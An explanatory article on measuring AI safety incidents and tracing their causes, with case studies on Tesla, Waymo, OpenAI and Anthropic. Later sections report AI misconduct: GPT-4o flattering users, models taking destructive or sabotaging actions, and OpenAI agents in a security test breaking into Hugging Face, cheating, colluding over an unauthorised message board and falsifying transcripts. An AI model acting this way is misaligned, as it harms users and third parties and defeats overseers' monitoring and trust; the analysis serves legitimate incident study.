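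Total harm from chatbots has probably grown. When use triples, the rate of harm per use has to fall by two-thirds to keep the total constant. In the self-harm estimates it fell by only 45%, and those estimates relied on a developer's assessment of its own improving models. For most kinds of harm, the public counts can't be used to tell whether AI systems have become more dangerous per use, because nobody outside the companies knows how much the systems were used.

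## Estimating what one measure did to an incident rate

A developer can learn more from its own incident counts than outsiders can from public databases, because it knows how many sessions it served and decides when a safety measure starts and who gets it. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that sometimes deletes files its users wanted to keep, and adds a step in which the agent asks for confirmation before deleting anything. To measure the step's effect, the company has to estimate how many such deletions would have happened without it. It can base the estimate on users who don't have the step yet, the trend before the step was added, or both.

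### Giving the measure to a random group first

In a randomised roll-out, the company picks half of its accounts at random, switches on the confirmation step for them, and compares incidents per million sessions in the two halves over the same weeks. A new model or a burst of press coverage affects both halves alike, so any difference beyond chance comes from the step. The company should count every session in the half that got the step, including sessions in which the user dismissed it without reading. Careful users are more likely to read it, so limiting the comparison to readers would mix the effect of their carefulness with the effect of the step.

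Detecting a change in the rate of rare incidents requires a very large trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate, the company needs roughly 49 incidents in the half without the step and 24 in the half with it. If the rate without the step is 3 incidents per million sessions, that takes about 16 million sessions in each half.

A company that wants everyone to have the measure soon can randomise the order instead. With four regions, it draws lots to decide which one gets the measure in February, March, April and May, and each month it compares the regions that have it with those still waiting. Companies otherwise often start with the customers they consider least risky, which makes the first comparisons too favourable to the measure.

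Randomisation doesn't help if the measure also affects the group that doesn't receive it. If a new filter blocks scammers on some accounts, they may move to the unprotected ones. The unprotected group's rate then rises, and the filter looks more effective than it will be once every account has it.

### Following the rate over time

If every user got the step on the same day, the company can use an interrupted time series, which compares the rate after that day with the rate that the earlier trend would have produced. For counts, the usual model is

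log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + a + bt + cD

where t is the month and D is 0 before the step and 1 from then on. Exposure has no coefficient to estimate, so twice as many sessions means twice as many expected incidents. The trend multiplies the rate by e^b every month, and the step multiplies it by e^c, a change of

100 × (e^c − 1)%

A c of −0.22 is therefore a fall of 20%, and a c of −1.10 is a fall of 67%.

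In this example, the company introduces the step at the start of month 5:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions (millions) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Incidents | 100 | 108 | 113 | 124 | 105 | 113 | 123 | 134 |
| Incidents per million | 100 | 90 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 47 | 42 | 38 |

From the first four months to the last four, the number of incidents rose by 7%, while the rate per session fell by 48%. The measure itself cut the rate by 20%. The rest of the fall came from a decline of 10% a month that began before the measure was introduced and continued at the same pace afterwards.

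Allowing for a trend makes the estimate less precise, because t and D rise together. If the measure starts halfway through a long series, the correlation between them is about 0.87, which doubles the standard error of c. The company then needs about four times as many incidents to get the same precision.

### When there are only a few incidents

There are often too few serious incidents to estimate a trend. Suppose the company recorded 12 incidents in 4 million sessions before the step and 5 in 5 million after it, so the rate fell from 3 per million to 1.

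If the step made no difference and the rate was otherwise constant, each of the 17 incidents had a 4/9 chance of falling in the earlier period, which had 4 of the 9 million sessions. The chance that 12 or more of them did is

P = Σ C(17, k) × (4/9)^k × (5/9)^(17 − k), for k from 12 to 17

where C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose k incidents out of 17. This comes to 2.7%. Including equally unlikely splits in the other direction raises it to about 5%. The exact 95% interval runs from a fall of 91% to a rise of 2%, so the data are fairly good evidence of some fall but say little about its size.

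The 2.7% holds only if the incidents were independent. If four careless users caused the first 12, with three deletions each, and two careless users caused the last five, the relevant split is four users to two. A split at least that favourable would arise by chance 25% of the time.

It also assumes that the rate wasn't already falling. If the rate would have dropped from 3 per million to 2 anyway, a result as good as 12 to 5 would occur 14% of the time even if the step had no effect.

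### A change of monitoring, or an unusually bad month

Suppose the company also changed its monitoring in the week it introduced the step. If the old monitoring caught 60% of deletions and the new monitoring catches 20%, the recorded rates of 3 and 1 per million both imply a real rate of 5 per million (3/0.6 and 1/0.2). The step had no effect, and the recorded fall came entirely from the change in monitoring. If the new monitoring catches a larger share of deletions than the old, the recorded fall understates the step's benefit.

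More data can't fix this, because c would still contain both effects. As with a change of test, the company could run the old and new monitoring side by side for a few weeks, or apply the new monitoring to stored logs from before the change.

The reason for introducing a measure can also distort its apparent effect. Suppose an agent causes 6 incidents a month on average, with only random variation. About once a year, it will have a month with 10 or more, and such months average 11. If the company adds a safety measure after one of them, incidents will fall from 11 to 6 on average, or by 45%, even if the measure is useless. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for an extreme month to be followed by a more ordinary one.

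If the 12 incidents in the earlier example prompted the company to act, the 2.7% no longer applies. Excluding the month that triggered the decision from the "before" period removes much of the bias but leaves less data.

### Comparing with a group that didn't get the measure

Difference-in-differences works for incident rates as it does for test scores, except that it is usually better to compare ratios than to subtract. Suppose that only business accounts got the confirmation step:

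| | Incidents per million before | Incidents per million after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business accounts | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Personal accounts | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |

The rate on personal accounts fell by 20% without the step. If the rate on business accounts would also have fallen by 20% without it, from 40 to 32, then the step reduced it from 32 to 20, or by 37.5%. Dividing the two rate ratios gives the same result (0.50/0.80 = 0.625). Subtracting the fall of 10 on personal accounts instead would give a counterfactual of 40 − 10 = 30 and an effect of 33%, so the estimate depends somewhat on whether the change on personal accounts is treated as a proportion or a difference.

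The method removes the effect of a change in monitoring if the change affected both groups equally. It can't remove regression to the mean if the company gave business accounts the step because of their bad month, since only their rate was unusually high. The company should also check that the two groups' rates moved together for several months before the step began.

### Tesla's Autosteer and the missing miles

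Driving automation has better data on exposure than other uses of AI, but problems with that data still made an early and widely repeated estimate wrong. In January 2017, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that it had opened after a fatal crash. It reported that crash rates had dropped "by almost 40 percent" after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane (NHTSA, 2017). Fortune (2017) presented this as support for Elon Musk's claim that Autopilot was preventing accidents.

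NHTSA had divided the number of crashes in which an airbag deployed by the miles driven before and after installation. It counted all miles, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot, and published neither the crash counts nor the mileage. Quality Control Systems Corp., a data-analysis firm, requested the data and received it 641 days later, after suing the government. The firm's findings are in Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019):

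| Mileage data | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| None; NHTSA assumed Autosteer was there from the start | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| A gap between the last reading before and the first one after | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| No reading before, only one after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
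| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

The bottom row shows 1.33 crashes per million miles before and 0.81 after, a fall of 39%. The 95% interval for the fall is about 21% to 52%, so chance can't explain it. But for 53% of the cars, those in the third and fourth rows, nobody knew the mileage at installation. NHTSA counted these cars' crashes before installation but left out some or all of the miles they had driven by then, which made the "before" rate too high.

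The gap in the third row alone was about 59 million miles, 2.6 times the earlier mileage that NHTSA counted for those cars. If all of those miles came before installation, the overall crash rate rose by 17%. If they all came after it, the rate fell by 51%. With an even split, it fell by 21%, and the missing earlier miles in the fourth row would shrink that fall. The data therefore can't show whether the crash rate rose or fell.

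For the 5,714 cars with exact mileage, the rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21. This is weak evidence that Autosteer was dangerous. Allowing only for chance, the increase could be anywhere from about 4% to 140%, and the "before" figures leave out cars destroyed in crashes before they could receive Autosteer. Quality Control Systems Corp. itself doubted the data, because its model implied that cars driven further were less likely to crash. Bishop (2019) recalculated the rates with error margins in *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*. In a passage quoted by Morgan (2019), he concluded that, if his analysis was right, Autosteer made little or no difference.

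Even complete mileage data wouldn't have isolated the effect of Autosteer. Tesla added automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before Autosteer, and some of the "before" miles were driven without them. According to NHTSA's report, Tesla also kept improving the emergency braking after Autopilot's release. Quality Control Systems Corp. points out that Teslas of the same models and years without Autopilot would have made a natural comparison group. A difference-in-differences analysis could then have removed the effect of any feature that both groups received at the same time.

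According to the same report, NHTSA was describing its assessment as "cursory" by May 2018. When the re-analysis appeared, NHTSA told Autocar only that it was reviewing the work with interest. A later NHTSA investigation examined whether Autopilot made drivers supervise the car less effectively.

### Waymo and human drivers

For Waymo's taxis, the measure is replacing the human driver, and there is no earlier period to compare with. The counterfactual is the number of crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

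Where the driving happens matters because crash rates vary greatly within a city. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8 crashes per million miles. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should instead be compared with a rate of 4.8 (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2).

Waymo adjusts its benchmark in this way. It uses police records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and weights each area by its own mileage there. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) applied a benchmark of this kind to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in crashes per million miles:

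| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

At about 170 million miles, Waymo had reported differences of 92%, 82% and 83%. The latest figure, 95%, corresponds to about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the 95% interval runs from roughly 85% to 99%, so the change from 92% to 95% isn't evidence that the cars improved.

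Waymo raised its estimate of the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The 32% figure is a national estimate, and the true share may differ in Waymo's cities, but no plausible value would eliminate the reduction.

The choice of human drivers to compare against also has a small effect. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with people driving the newest cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so newer cars explain little of the gap.

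The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made an independent comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of crashes involving self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Of Waymo's driverless crashes, 64 met that standard. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

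The results varied much more by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. This may be partly because Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with the human rate for the whole urban area and didn't weight that rate towards the districts where Waymo drives most. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one crash more or less would change the result by about half.

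Some of the reduction in injuries also comes from driverless cars having nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that this was true of 52% of driverless cars in crashes. Among fairly serious crashes, 28% of those involving a driverless car injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of that gap, which is a benefit but not evidence of better driving.

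These comparisons estimate the effect of Waymo's whole service, including its cars, its software and the lack of a driver. They can't show the effect of a particular software update. Measuring that would require releasing the update to some cars before others, or having a series of monthly rates with the date of each update.

### When the mileage is missing or the reporting rules change

Most other self-driving companies don't publish their mileage, so Jang uses how often a car is struck as a measure of how much it drives. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, human drivers strike other cars as often as they are struck, a ratio of 1. For driverless cars the ratio was 0.12, which suggests that they run into other cars about 88% less often than people do.

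This assumes that driverless cars are struck as often per mile as other cars. In Teoh and colleagues' mileage data, Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, but others also rear-ended them 40% less often. The method would therefore have given a ratio of 0.09/0.60 = 0.15, a reduction of 85% instead of 91%. The error is fairly small and, in this case, understates the benefit.

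Changes in reporting rules are a bigger problem for anyone tracking crashes over time. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars since 2021. The rules at first covered any physical contact, but an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 moved the threshold closer to the one for police reports. Teoh and colleagues judged only 22% of the 736 earlier crashes in their sample to be definitely or possibly police-reportable. If the new rules had covered only such crashes, the count would have dropped by 78% with no change in how the cars drove.

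A company that updated its software that week would see a large improvement in its raw count that the update didn't cause. Analysts can avoid this error by counting only crashes that companies had to report under both sets of rules, such as those with an airbag deployment. Teoh and colleagues' data end in December 2024, so the rule change doesn't affect their result.

### ChatGPT and conversations about distress

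For chatbots, the developer usually supplies the incident count, the definition of an incident and the measure of use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that a model update on 3 October 2025 reduced undesired responses by 65–80%. A response counted as undesired, whether or not it harmed anyone, if it didn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines for conversations about psychosis or mania, suicide or self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI.

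OpenAI first estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The estimates rely on systems that flag conversations, and OpenAI acknowledges that these systems make mistakes. Because the events are so rare, even a small rate of false flags can inflate the estimate. If 70 of every 100,000 users have symptoms, and the system flags 80% of them plus 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 56 people correctly and about 100 wrongly, so the estimate will be more than twice the true figure.

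OpenAI had three kinds of evidence for the improvement, each with a different design. The table gives the reduction in undesired responses, calculated for the automated tests from the scores before and after:

| Evidence | Compared with | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | GPT-5 of 15 August | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Automated tests on hard cases | GPT-5 of 15 August | 89% | 61% | 94% |
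| Clinicians' ratings on hard cases | GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The figures for real conversations are the closest to an incident rate, but they come from a before-and-after comparison without a control group. Around the same time, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It attributes the 65% reduction in undesired responses about self-harm to the new model and additional safeguards together. OpenAI didn't say who or what graded the real conversations. It also didn't give the rates before and after, so outsiders can't calculate how many undesired responses remained.

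The automated tests keep the prompts fixed and change only the model. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and this favours the new model. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 20% of prompts, but on different ones. On a test made only of prompts that the old model fails, the old model will score 0% and the new one 80% or more.

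OpenAI's two older self-harm tests also consist of hard cases, but they existed before the August model. Failures on them fell by 47% and 44%. Failures also fell in eight of nine categories outside mental health, such as hate and personal data, with a median reduction of 26%. If those categories are used as a comparison group, self-harm failures fell by about a quarter beyond the general improvement. This estimate is rough because the same training may also have improved the other categories, in which case the comparison removes part of its effect.

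Clinicians are the most independent graders here, although OpenAI recruited them. They rated more than 1,800 responses, but they compared against GPT-4o, an older model, so their results don't isolate the effect of the October update. They also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, which is about what we would expect if each misjudged 15% of responses at random. With that error rate, a true fall in undesired responses from 40% to 10% (a 75% reduction) would appear as a fall from 43% to 22% (a 49% reduction). Disagreement between clinicians may therefore explain part of the difference between their results and OpenAI's.

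A staged roll-out could have given better evidence of the new model's effect. OpenAI could have given the model to a random 90% of users for the first two weeks, kept every other safeguard the same for everyone, and asked clinicians to grade conversations from both groups without telling them which model had answered. Deliberately leaving people in distress with a worse model is hard to justify once the new one is clearly better. Randomising is easier to justify when a company has to release an update gradually anyway, because some users will have to wait however the company decides who goes first.

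## Tracing one failure to one change

A staged roll-out estimates how much an update changes the rate of bad responses, but a developer whose product has suddenly got worse more urgently needs to know what to undo. Investigators list every recent change with its date and use logs to find which users and requests had the problem. Then they undo the suspected change (a rollback) and see whether the problem stops. The best evidence comes from restoring that change in a test copy, with everything else unchanged, and seeing the failure return.

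Suppose users of a coding agent start losing files on 10 June. The company changed its prompt on 3 June, its memory feature on 9 June and its model on 12 June. The new model can't have started the losses. If the logs show losses only in sessions that used the memory feature, and a test copy loses files only when that feature is on, another explanation is unlikely. This kind of investigation can identify a cause from a handful of cases, too few for the statistical methods described so far, but it doesn't produce an incident rate.

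Rare failures are much harder to reproduce. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a tester needs about 370 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 50 attempts, the tester would miss it two-thirds of the time.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

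The timing and the rollback are good evidence that the update caused the behaviour, but they don't show which part of the update was responsible. It combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

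An interaction like this would explain why testing the changes separately hadn't revealed the problem. But OpenAI reported no experiment that removed or restored one change at a time, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. It also differs from OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback (quoted on 30 April in Willison, 2025).

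OpenAI could have tested the role of the ratings by retraining the update without them. If the retrained model had been just as sycophantic, the ratings weren't necessary to cause the problem. Adding only the ratings to the previous version's training would have shown whether they were sufficient to cause it. With five changes, leaving out each one in turn takes five training runs, far fewer than testing every combination would take.

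The update had also done well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it before release. OpenAI judged such tests by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. Training had rewarded high ratings too, so the test partly measured whether the model had learned to please people. An A/B test can show that an update raised ratings, but not that higher ratings mean better answers.

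OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good too, and none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

### Three faults on Claude's servers

In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

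| Fault | Began | Models affected | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | New routing from 4 September |
| Errors corrupted the output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 2 September |
| The software sometimes dropped the most likely next token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rollbacks from 4 September |

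The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16%. Complaints jumped the same day, so someone going by the dates alone would blame that change. Undoing the change would have helped most users but left the original fault in place.

The corrupted output was easier to recognise. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The problem didn't occur on other companies' platforms that offered the same models, so the models were an unlikely cause.

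Anthropic had the most direct kind of evidence of what caused the dropped tokens. Its engineers reduced the fault to a short program that gave wrong results on Google's TPU chips and correct ones on ordinary processors. This was difficult because the fault appeared or disappeared depending on what other operations ran nearby and even on whether debugging tools were on.

The evidence was weaker for the other models. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and found that complaints about Opus 3 were compatible with it. It added Opus 3 to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, the day it rolled back the change on that model. The engineers couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change anyway, which was a sensible precaution. Any later improvement in Sonnet 4 can't confirm that the fault had affected it, because Anthropic was fixing two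 other faults on the same model at about the same time.

The three faults took longer to discover because the first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups all missed the faults. Anthropic blames noisy evaluations and Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. The routing fault would have been hard to detect with any ordinary benchmark. It affected 0.8% of requests, so even if it had turned every affected answer from right to wrong, it would have lowered the score by at most 0.8 points, well within the margin of error on a 500-question test.

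A comparison of users who complained with those who didn't would have been more sensitive. About 30% of active Claude Code users had at least one request go to the wrong type of server. If that group made up 70% of the users who complained, its members would have complained at 5.4 times the rate of other users. Some of that difference could arise because heavy users have more chances both to hit the fault and to find something to complain about. Anthropic didn't publish such a comparison.

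### The complaints about Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the product. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were waiting too long. On 26 March it released code meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but a bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn as well. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short. The changes overlapped only partly:

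| Dates in 2026 | Lower effort | Deleted reasoning | Short replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | No | No | Yes |

The bug was still deleting reasoning when Anthropic restored the higher effort on 7 April, so complaints could have continued after that rollback even if lower effort had caused many of the earlier ones. The days from 10 to 15 April are a better check, because complaints should have fallen among users who had installed the fix. Anthropic hasn't published daily figures, so outsiders can't see whether that happened.

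Anthropic could quickly rule out the models and the servers, because its API, which gives other companies' software access to the models, was unaffected. The evidence for the three changes then differed:

- Anthropic's tests had already found slightly worse results at medium effort. The company knew about this loss but misjudged how much users would mind.
- The code for deleting reasoning showed how the bug worked, and it fitted the reports of forgetfulness and repetition. The bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their usage limits too fast. One mechanism that explains two apparently unrelated complaints is more credible than one that explains only the first.
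- For the short replies, Anthropic ran an ablation. It removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using more evaluations than it had before release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The ablation is the closest of these to a controlled experiment. When many lines are tested on many evaluations, a single 3% drop could easily be luck, although finding it in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic doesn't give a margin of error. It also thinks the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so the same line might be harmless in a different prompt.

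The bug took more than a week to find and confirm. Two unrelated changes had made it hard to reproduce. One was an experiment that ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by employees. It appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, which few tests are likely to include.

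Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. This is only one bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how often either model reports bugs in sound code.

### Replaying a case from just before the failure

Rerunning an old code review with a newer model is a simple form of replay. For an agent, investigators take the record of a real session, cut it just before the failure, and have a model continue from there. The user's request and all earlier steps stay fixed, so investigators can vary only the model or one of its settings. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, using Claude Code transcripts cut just before a destructive action.

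Real transcripts have an advantage over invented scenarios because a model is less likely to recognise them as tests. Replay could also have helped with the Claude Code bug, since engineers could have continued the same sessions with and without the earlier reasoning and counted the mistakes.

A replay measures only one of the two factors in

destructive actions per session = risky situations per session × share in which the model acts destructively

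Suppose a new model is half as likely to destroy users' files in a risky situation. If it also works longer without supervision and reaches twice as many of these situations, users will lose as many files as before. Measuring how often these situations arise requires a random sample of new sessions.

The choice of transcripts can also make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose an old model reaches 1,000 risky situations. In 900 of them it has a 2% chance of acting destructively, and in the other 100 it has a 50% chance. It will act destructively about 68 times. If investigators replay those 68 cases with the same model, it will act destructively in only about 37% of them, because chance contributed to many of the original failures. A new model that was no safer would therefore seem to have prevented about 63% of the failures.

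Replaying both models several times on each transcript removes that error. But the comparison still favours the new model when the cases are ones the old model tended to handle badly, as in OpenAI's tests of conversations about distress. Anthropic similarly warns in the Mythos Preview system card that Opus 4.6's rate on a hallucination test is too high because Anthropic selected prompts on which that model tended to hallucinate.

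A new model might also never have taken the earlier steps in the transcript. A related test placed models partway through an attempt to compromise research. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that Opus 4.6 continued the attempt in 3% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. Those figures measure how often a model continues such an attempt, not how often it would start one.

Replay can show that a model acts destructively, but not why. Anthropic examined the internal states of the later Mythos 5 and found signs that the model knew its reckless or destructive actions were transgressive as it took them, which a count of replayed actions could not have revealed.

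### Motive and causes in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. No human had told them to. Investigators inferred a motive from the agents' messages to one another and their written reasoning.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour that contributed to the incident: cheating, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. OpenAI calls attempts to cheat "a primary driver", but says only that training which reinforced similar cheating "may have contributed". It believes, but does not claim to have shown, that the unauthorised communication grew out of training models to work together.

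The evidence on impossible tasks is fairly strong. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others. This may be partly because agents with solvable tasks finished early. If so, a time limit might have prevented much of the activity even with the impossible tasks still in the test.

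OpenAI also found that it had failed to apply its usual safeguards and monitoring to these evaluations, and that staff had noticed some of the behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and system prompt. The test is better causal evidence than the logs because OpenAI changed the conditions itself. But OpenAI changed the scaffold and the prompt together, and it probably tested other models, since it had locked away the model mainly responsible for the incident.

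METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the test's automatic scorer rather than to steal answers. Many agents already had the answers they needed and would have gained nothing by stealing them again, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI agrees that this belief kept many agents going, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

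METR described its findings as preliminary and said it was less confident than it would be about a simpler incident. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. The model made mistakes that the team sometimes took a while to notice, and because other copies of it had joined the attack, METR couldn't rule out that its account was misleading. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases METR found were small and obvious.

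METR couldn't run the model mainly responsible for the attack, so it couldn't remove the other agents' messages and replay an agent's decision to join. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in. But OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so METR had no proper comparison group.

METR's remit did not include how training produced the behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own account covers the period from before the attack to the days after it, while METR looked almost entirely at one week. A review of one week can find what triggered an attack but will tend to miss causes from months earlier.

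### Necessary causes and unnoticed faults

An incident can have several necessary causes, and removing any one would have prevented it. Suppose the Hugging Face attack needed the impossible tasks, the message board and the lack of monitoring. Each would then account for 100% of the incident, so dividing the blame into shares that add up to 100% would make no sense. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

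When a failure has several necessary causes, which one people call "the" cause often depends on what they can change. The token fault on Claude's servers came from an error in Google's compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 for another problem hid the error until Anthropic removed the workaround in August. Restoring the workaround would have stopped the symptom, while fixing the compiler would remove the error itself.

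Another problem with a rollback is that it reverses everything in a release. Undoing the GPT-4o update removed the fresher data along with whatever had caused the sycophancy. If each change has its own switch, a developer can undo the changes separately and keep the harmless ones. That works for prompts and software, but undoing a change made in training usually requires another training run. Announcing a rollback can also reduce complaints by itself, because people stop reporting a problem they think the company has fixed.

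Developers also investigate only the cases that someone notices. The routing fault had affected Sonnet 4 for 24 days before the 29 August change helped increase its frequency by a factor of up to 20. If it had stayed at 0.8% of requests, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find it. Published investigations are therefore weak evidence of how common such faults are, and companies also choose which ones to publish.

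A search prompted by complaints may also find a real bug that didn't cause them, since two months of changes at a large software company will almost always contain some bugs. A developer can estimate how common a fault is by looking for its characteristic signs in a random sample of logs, including those of users who never complained. Anthropic has added a check for unexpected characters to its release process, which could catch another fault of that kind before any user sees it.
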